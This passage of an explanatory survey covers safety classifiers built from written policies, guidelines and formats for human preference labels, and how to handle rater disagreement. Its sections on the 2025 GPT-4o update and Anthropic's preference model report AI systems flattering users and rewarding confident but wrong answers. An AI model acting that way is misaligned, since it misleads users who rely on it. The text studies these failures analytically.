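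Models can also disagree about how to apply the same real policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the policy of the social network Bluesky. Gemma labelled a post containing a crude insult to Christ and to the reader "intolerance", while Qwen labelled it "rude". When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness and Qwen its exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in these cases, and they agreed with each other only 40% of the time.

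### Generating examples from a written policy

Traditional moderation classifiers infer the policy they enforce from thousands of examples that people have labelled, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. They are never given the policy itself, so changing it means retraining the classifier, usually after relabelling examples.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of the relabelling. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had its model Claude generate many prompts and replies of each kind, varied their language and style, and trained classifiers on them. It added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms. Each generated example gets its label largely from the part of the list it was written to illustrate,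 so people don't have to judge each one.

When the rules change, developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain. Until they do, the old boundary stays in the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights also reflect how Claude interpreted each item on the list. Real cases may look different from the generated ones, as with artificial nodules in lung scans.

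*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier whose weights anyone can download, specifies the boundary between harmful and harmless content in more detail. Its developers finalized the constitution before generating any data, and for each kind of harm they listed legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. They used these to generate harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, because a list of forbidden subjects doesn't by itself define what is acceptable within those subjects.

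Anthropic's later version also gives the classifier more context, which helps because some replies look harmless only when read alone. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system evaluated users' messages and the model's replies separately, while the new one evaluates each reply together with the message that prompted it. In tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards, this change cut successful attempts by more than half.

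Measuring these classifiers' accuracy requires more labels. In a public trial of the 2025 system, Claude graded each attempt by comparing the reply with an answer from a model that had no safeguards. A reply counted as harmful if it shared enough detail with that answer, so the definition of harmful depended on the comparison answer and the amount of overlap required. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

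False alarms also need a definition, because a refusal is a false alarm only if somebody has decided that the query was harmless. Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives the same figure as the share of all production traffic refused. The two shares will be close if nearly all traffic is harmless.

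### Reading the policy at the time of use

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and classifies the content. A gaming forum could give it a rule against posts about cheating and rewrite the rule the next day without retraining the model.

Developers can then easily change the policy, but not how the model interprets it. OpenAI says it based the model on an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgements. The model may therefore keep those experts' habits, such as how much benefit of the doubt they gave, under every policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply, so the reasoning isn't a dependable check for these habits.

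According to the same report, the larger of the two models was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. The test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference label on all of them. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 47%. OpenAI calls the reference labels a "golden set" but doesn't say who made them or how often those people agreed.

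On two public datasets, the larger model scored 82.9% and 79.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI gave the model OpenAI's own policies or a short prompt adapted from them. These may differ from the instructions the original raters followed, so some apparent errors may be differences in definition. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy alone.

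Tests from 2026 show that a model's earlier training can limit how well it applies a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta had trained on a fixed list of harms. On 1,000 random posts, its F1 score rose from 0.14 with its own list to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it was built from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, and social media posts were a hard test for Llama Guard because Meta designed it for conversations with chatbots. But Llama Guard also did worse than Llama 4 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where unsafe content was common.

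Adding specific rules and exceptions to brief descriptions of each label roughly halved the share of posts that the general models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25%. The researchers produced the reference labels themselves, with two labelling each post and a third settling disagreements. They judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe, and they count these as Bluesky's errors. That is debatable, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow and presumably has some authority over what its own policy means.

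Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, isolate the effect of the definition more cleanly. They had one model, GPT-5.4, label the same 392 conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them published by other organisations. For non-violent crime, the labels under two definitions differed in 21% to 59% of conversations, depending on the pair. For hate speech, they differed in 0.3% to 2%. This is perhaps because most definitions of hate speech centre on attacks against protected groups, whereas "non-violent crime" might or might not include copyright infringement.

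Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, propose a much longer definition for each category. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used it to judge whether users intended harassment in a separate set of real chatbot conversations. They disagreed on one of every 1,000 conversations, down from 24 with a paragraph-long definition. Disagreement between the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and Opus fell from 15 per 1,000 to 3.

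The improvement is real but probably overstates how well the method works. Much of the added text lists exclusions, such as insults in fiction with no real target. If both models flag fewer conversations, they have fewer opportunities to disagree, even if they don't understand the rules any better. Models may also agree because they misread the rules in the same way.

People had more trouble with the long documents. Three human raters disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three models reading the same text. Some raters put a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as crime. Röttger's raters did well with detailed guidelines, but they answered only one question about each post. Berlin and Swanda conclude that people should write the rules and models should do the labelling. The models' interpretation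 of the rules would then become the ground truth.

Even with the long definitions, the three strongest models had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample and found that most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different passage of the same document. Over 30 of the disagreements involved role-play about real people. To settle such cases, a human adjudicator had to decide how suspicious to be of the user. The documents included settings for this, such as "high" and "moderate", but the models still reached different answers.

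## What do preference labels tell a reward model?

A preference label records which reply a rater chose, but not why. The reward model can therefore learn a laboratory's idea of a good reply only through raters' choices, which depend on what the laboratory tells raters, what it shows them and how it words the question.

### What raters were told in 2022

OpenAI described its guidelines in unusual detail when it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair in the ranking (Ouyang, Wu et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

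Under the published excerpt, raters should look for replies that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful reply corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A harmless reply avoids, among other things, bad real-world advice. When these aims conflict, truth and harmlessness usually come first. But raters should favour a much more helpful reply if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject isn't high-stakes, like medicine or law. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

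Those were the guidelines for evaluating the finished models. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues say that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. They also say that the evaluation priorities were "what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a different definition of a good reply from the one the evaluators applied. If a user wants to lose ten kilos in a month, contractors following the training guidelines might prefer a detailed crash diet to a shorter reply that warns against crash diets, while evaluators might prefer the warning.

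Despite this mismatch, raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The training and evaluation rules may rarely have conflicted, since contractors marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. But truth and apparent helpfulness can conflict on any factual question. Without a second reward model trained under the evaluation rule, we can't tell how much the mismatch hurt performance.

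OpenAI also changed what it asked about harm. Contractors at first judged whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how customers would use the reply. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the reply contained violence or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer, but they are less direct measures of the harm that OpenAI wanted to prevent.

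The labels didn't depend heavily on which contractors supplied them. When Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But all five groups worked from OpenAI's guidelines, so the test shows that a reward model can generalise to new people who apply the same definition, not how well it would predict the choices of people who apply a different one.

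Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. They largely relied on their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful". Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking, although at one stage about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not check whether the workers chose the right replies.

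In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's labels were mostly descriptive and OpenAI's were closer to prescriptive. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. The guidelines may explain part of this difference, but the companies measured agreement on different replies and between different pairs of people, and OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers.

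Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The preference model, Anthropic's name for its reward model, scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It made three confident errors, each time preferring a sophisticated but misleading reply to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The preference model strongly favoured the other reply, which explained the Electoral College at some length but gave the wrong numbers for both the total electors and those needed to win.

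Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading reply themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. But the labels also make the mistake unsurprising, because a rater who doesn't check facts can reward only the appearance of accuracy. The preference model did well at predicting these ratings, and its scores closely matched how often workers chose each reply. One could even defend its answer on the election, since a user who knows nothing about the Electoral College could learn more from a partly wrong explanation than from none. Anthropic's test counts that answer as an error because it prioritizes honesty.

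The harmlessness labels had a different problem. Workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply. For a single pair, this gives the same information as choosing the less harmful reply. But the conversation continued from the chosen reply, which affected what workers compared next, and these conversations became more and more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that other developers have workers choose the better reply.

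### Scores or comparisons

The answer format also affects the labels. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that includes "tie" with an eight-point scale, like Anthropic's, that forces raters to favor one reply. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. Lambert says most developers reduce their comparisons to a chosen and a rejected reply.

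A laboratory can also ask raters to score each reply separately and treat the higher score as the preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether this gives the same answer as a direct comparison. Crowd workers scored 1,000 replies from 1 to 7, while other workers compared the same replies in 500 pairs and could call a tie. Each label in the results below combines three workers' judgements.

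| Scores and direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Favour the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% |
| Favour opposite replies | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. Most of that disagreement involves ties, which are common when workers give most replies a score above 4. Reversals are rarer, but they make up about a third of the pairs for which neither method produced a tie.

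Some of the disagreement comes from the workers rather than the format. Different workers supplied the scores and the comparisons, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. When a fourth worker compared the pairs, the choices matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half a match. Counting the table the same way gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table combines three people's judgements on both sides, which should raise agreement. Even so, much of the 60% is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

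Other results suggest that format matters too. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, supplied both kinds of label for 42,000 pairs, and the two disagreed on 58% of them. Some of the disagreement came from sensitivity to order, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the replies changed the model's answer. Seeing both replies at once also seems to change the scores. When raters scored two replies side by side on the same seven-point scale, the result disagreed with the separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs.

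Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca, a small language model, and had people judge the chosen replies against those of a stronger model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate compared with picking a reply at random.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared replies | Gain when people scored replies |
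|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Bansal and colleagues interpret this as each training format doing better when the evaluation uses the same format. The evidence is good for comparisons, but the 0.7-point lead for scores could easily be due to chance on a test of 553 prompts. A safer conclusion is that training on comparisons looks much better than training on scores when people judge the results by comparing them, and no better when people score them.

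### What raters see and what the question asks

Researchers can't easily tell whether a new question produced better labels when nobody knows what the raters value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving participants the values. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths, and an algorithm estimated the game's points from their choices.

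Two people who know how the points work can still disagree about which path is better. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On one path, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A person who judges by points earned so far prefers the path with the coins. A person who judges by the quality of the decisions prefers the direct path, because its best possible final total is 45, compared with 41 for the path with the coins, which leaves the vehicle eight moves away.

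The algorithm has to assume that raters use one of these standards. If it assumes the wrong one, it will misread their choices and may learn the wrong values for coins and moves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judged instead of changing the algorithm's assumption. In separate experiments, they showed each path's figures on screen, trained people to work out the figures themselves, or only reworded the question. In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

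| What changed | Standard encouraged | Did choices move towards it? | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points earned | Yes | Better |
| Figures on screen | Quality of decisions | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points earned | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Quality of decisions | Yes | Better |
| Wording | Points earned | Slightly | Better |
| Wording | Quality of decisions | Not clearly | Better |

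"Better" means that the learned reward more often led to near-perfect play. The third row is surprising because people followed the intended standard more closely, but the algorithm learned less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability. Several different rewards can fit the same choices, so even consistent labels may not show which reward is right.

Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but the clearest shift was towards judging the quality of decisions.

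The experiments with training and wording had only nine or ten people in each group, and the last column of the table comes from the researchers' reading of graphs, not statistical tests. The two standards also largely coincide in most chatbot training, which treats each reply as a single step. The difference could matter more as developers train on whole conversations. A rater might judge a maths tutor's reply by whether it solves today's problem or by whether the student could solve the next one alone, and "Which reply do you prefer?" doesn't specify which standard to use.

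### Is there a preference to record?

These studies take it for granted that raters have preferences for a question to bring out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. The argument draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same question a few months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds and give examples in which one person scored the same reply more than once:

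- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no view. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
- A constructed preference is one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
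- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a lapse of attention. When a chatbot merely repeated a user's question, one rater gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
- A genuine preference reflects something the rater cares about, even if the view isn't settled. One rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

The paper recommends giving full weight in training only to genuine preferences, excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question when raters construct preferences, and fixing the task when it produces artifacts.

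Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks to tell these responses apart. Developers can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or look for a coherent position across several items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting".

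Asking raters to label the same items again helps show whether their choices reflect firm preferences, which a single round of labels cannot. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose reply A over reply B. Perhaps 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or perhaps 20 firmly prefer A and the other 80 have no preference and choose at random, so that half of them pick A. The reward model learns the same difference in score from both groups, even though a chatbot that gives reply A disappoints 40 people in the first group and nobody in the second. If the developers ask again, everyone in the first group will repeat their answer, but only about 60% of the second group will.

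The paper's argument for checking is stronger than its evidence that this is a serious problem in practice. Its examples of repeated scores come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They acknowledge that these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because they looked only at inconsistent cases.

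The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from their assumption that nobody has real preferences about such exchanges, though they treat it as support for their categories. A rater may also have judged a greeting against the other replies on the screen. The data are also scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

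For harm, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and counted a rater as inconsistent if their scores for a pair differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 240 of 673 cases. But their later analysis found that four of the seven pairs differ in harm. In one pair, for example, one prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The published percentages imply that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater had simply given the more harmful prompt the higher score.

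The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged that they differed only in wording. Still, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request. Even here, someone reading quickly might have taken the second request for ordinary engineering because it referred to maximising the reactor's power output, but 0 would still be a poor score.

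In the paper, dropping the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the average majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. In this analysis, raters are less consistent the more their scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of prompts they scored. Someone who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking tends to look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. This method may therefore remove some of the raters who draw the finest distinctions.

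This could also help explain why the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Splitting raters into a stricter and a more lenient half would change the verdict on borderline prompts, whatever the reason for the split. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters were counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones were. The 18.6% may combine the two, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 is 18.6% of only about 91.

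Defenders of current methods reply that better statistics can handle all this. A model of raters' errors can include a separate setting for each person, so it could detect that one rater scores everything 20 points too low, or that another's scores for greetings carry no information. Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency instead of erring equally in both directions, and that the four kinds of response need different remedies. The first objection isn't very strong, because a setting for each rater is well suited to correcting leniency. The second is stronger, because no statistical adjustment can recover an opinion that a rater didn't have, or show what raters would have said if the question had been clear. Even a richer model usually needs repeated items, because the two groups of 100 raters look identical without them.

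Repeating some labels is inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. They didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it is still an open question whether doing so would improve the model.

### Approval from users

Chatbot users can supply preference labels without receiving any guidelines. ChatGPT lets them give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up might mean that the reply was correct, that it was pleasant to read, or that it told the user what they wanted to hear.

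In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them excessively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

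This can happen without any change in the primary reward model. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward makes up 70% of the total and user approval the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.69. If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training encourages it instead.

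OpenAI's tests before release were poorly suited to catching the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, the company told its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because trials with users had gone well. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much people used the model. OpenAI was therefore judging the update partly by the same kind of approval that had helped train it.

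The episode doesn't isolate the effect of user approval, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI says only that they "may have played a part". It also considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A rating is most informative when the user can see the fault, such as a reply that ignores the question, and much less so when the fault is hidden, such as a business plan that will fail next year. Anthropic's workers similarly could not judge a web address that they never opened.

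OpenAI responded by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when a user discovers the mistake later, but such a label takes longer to collect, and many things besides the chatbot can affect it. It also still measures how users feel about the advice, so a person whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured about a slow-growing tumour could stay satisfied for months.

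## Whose judgement should count when raters disagree?

Suppose 60 raters approve of a chatbot's reply and 40 object to it. Whether the 40 are mistaken, well informed or outvoted depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to review. They can give evidence about a fact or what a community thinks. Or they can have authority because of who they are, in which case their answers bind the developer even if the developer thinks those answers are wrong.

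Each role implies a different way of collecting labels. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who tend to answer as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the developer's own answers, or by agreement between raters | One answer per case |
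| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | By agreement between raters | Usually one answer per case |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement, and not against the developer's answers | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement, and not against the developer's answers | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

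The best argument for treating raters as an extension of the company's judgement is that somebody has to answer for what a chatbot says. A company that writes the rules and overrules raters who depart from them can't blame the raters afterwards. It also has a fair claim to decide matters such as tone. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". If that is the aim, critics need to argue that the company shouldn't decide the question alone, rather than that its raters don't represent the public.

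The case for treating raters as evidence is that they often know things developers don't. A pharmacist knows more about doses, and people who are regularly insulted for their religion may recognise an insult that outsiders miss. Coyne argues that for harms like these, a wide range of raters matters more than a proportional sample, because a group too small to affect the average may still know something that nobody else does.

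It makes sense to give raters authority over questions that reasonable people keep disagreeing about and no fact settles. A handful of employees seem to have no special right to choose an answer that will affect millions of people. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" and says that they must be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that raters answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. This only partly answers the objection, because the law usually protects such an agency, while a company can dissolve a panel whose decisions it dislikes.

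Some combinations of roles defeat their own purpose. A developer that recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its researchers gets neither the public's judgement nor an efficient copy of its own views. Vague instructions can have a similar effect. Röttger and colleagues gave raters a short definition of hate speech, which left them relying on their own opinions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little. A company might also say that representative raters made a decision that it had controlled itself, and so appear less responsible than it is.

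### One reply about abortion

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. The reply gives equal space to the arguments about a woman's control of her body and about the moral status of the fetus, and it uses the word "fetus" throughout. Of 100 raters, half support legal abortion and half oppose it. Forty-five of the supporters and 15 of the opponents consider the reply even-handed.

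If the raters' job is to apply the company's judgement, the company's policy determines the correct label. If that policy defines even-handedness as equal space and medical vocabulary, the reply passes, and the 40 raters who failed it misapplied the rule.

If raters are giving evidence about facts, the developer first has to find the parts of the question that have factual answers, such as whether the reply states the law correctly and whether it puts the case against abortion as opponents would put it. Opponents are better placed to judge the second, so the 35 who objected may deserve more weight than the 45 supporters who saw nothing wrong.

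The labels show that 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents in the community find the reply fair, but the overall figure of 60% depends on the developer's choice to use equal numbers of each. If supporters made up 80% of the raters, the figure would be 78%. If they made up 20%, it would be 42%, and the majority label would change from "fair" to "not fair" even though nobody's opinion had changed.

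Raters with authority would decide how the chatbot should behave, for instance whether it should describe each side in that side's own words, and the company would comply even if its staff disagreed. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies. Giving raters this authority seems right for choosing the standard, but the majority might not choose an even-handed one. If 80% of a country is on one side, a representative panel could vote for wording that the other side finds insulting. Coyne would limit raters with authority to reasonable interpretations of the concept, but somebody then has to judge what is reasonable.

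Coyne mainly advises developers to stop asking raters for a single overall judgement. Developers could instead collect separate labels for accuracy, offensiveness, style and political stance, each from raters in a suitable role. They would still have to decide how much each label counts towards the final reward, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of who should decide.

### Adjudicators, majorities, soft labels and juries

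Researchers are divided mainly over whether to remove disagreement between raters. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak perspectivism, which gathers several opinions and reduces them to one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps all the opinions through training or testing. They favour paying more attention to disagreement even in medicine, where people tend to assume that answers are objective.

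Expert adjudication produces a single label by asking a senior judge to decide or having experts talk until they agree. It makes sense when few people have the relevant knowledge and the question has a correct answer. But experts who trained in the same way may all miss the same thing, and discussion can't bring out a view that none of them holds. Adjudication also gives individuals great influence. In a study of skin lesions, one German pathologist's opinion settled 9% of the labels. People with less status may keep quiet in a meeting, so some projects use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

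Condorcet's jury theorem is a mathematical argument for majority vote. If each of 11 raters has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 75% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further. Basile and colleagues warn that this can happen with complex cases, where most raters are wrong and the real experts are a minority.

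One proposed safeguard is to use at least 12 raters and discard any case without a statistically significant majority. On a yes-or-no question, 12 raters would have to split at least 10 to 2 to pass the usual 5% test. The dataset would lose most of its contested cases, much as early saliency datasets lost cluttered photographs.

When the disagreement is about values, the theorem doesn't apply, and the majority overrides everyone else. This can be hard to see because developers usually test a classifier against majority labels too. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task in which a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly accounted for labels from outside the majority. Pooling preference labels without a vote doesn't avoid the issue, since a reward model trained on pooled comparisons may follow the Borda count, a voting rule.

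Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that many splits between raters contain information that developers shouldn't throw away. For example, if someone is asked "Everything ok?" and answers "I'm just mad at my agent", a rater could defend labelling the answer as yes or no. One study of language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, found plausible variation of this kind in at least a fifth of its data. Soft labels preserve these splits by turning a 60–40 vote into a training target of 0.6 instead of 1.

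A test can only measure the benefit of soft labels if it uses them too. Suppose one classifier gives the 60–40 case a score of 0.95 and another gives it 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts both as correct, while cross-entropy against the soft label is 1.23 for the overconfident classifier and 0.67 for the other. Yet Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still tested their methods against single labels.

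One objection to soft labels is that they preserve mistakes. If one rater in ten clicks the wrong button, the case gets the same 0.9 as a case where one in ten disagrees on principle. Gordon and colleagues add that a soft label records how many people disagree but not who they are or why. A moderator still has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a score of 0.6 doesn't settle whose objection should prevail.

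They instead let the developer choose a jury. They used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. The raters had given details such as their race, gender and politics. The researchers trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. The developer specifies who should fill 12 seats, perhaps six women and six men. The system then draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

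The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives each comment one score. A version given only each rater's group memberships was off by 0.81. Group membership alone produced less than a third of the improvement, which is a reason not to treat one woman's or one conservative's ratings as representative of the whole group.

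Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be the more divisive ones. Some of these differences may have come from the new model rather than the new juries, because the comparison changed both. The experiment also can't show that the new verdicts were better, since that depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

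Jury learning requires someone to choose the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. Coyne classifies jury learning under authority, but a developer who can keep changing the jury until its decisions look right may only be applying their own judgement. The jurors are also simulations of real raters, who never see the new comment, discuss it or agree to judge it. A platform could still use their predicted votes to deflect blame for an unpopular decision.

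### Telling a mistake from a difference of view

All these methods would work better if developers knew which disagreements were mistakes. Plank treats slips of attention as errors and plausible differences as variation, but says that separating them in practice remains an open problem. Asking raters again helps, because a rater who slipped will often give a different answer, although people without firm views do that too. If raters give written reasons, developers can usually identify those who misread the case. A rater who lacked some fact may change the label after learning it. Disagreement that remains after these checks, and that recurs among people with similar experience, is more likely to be a real difference of view, though it could still be a shared prejudice or misconception.

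Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate the sources of disagreement statistically. They begin by assuming that each item has one true label, and write a rater's tendency to give it as

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

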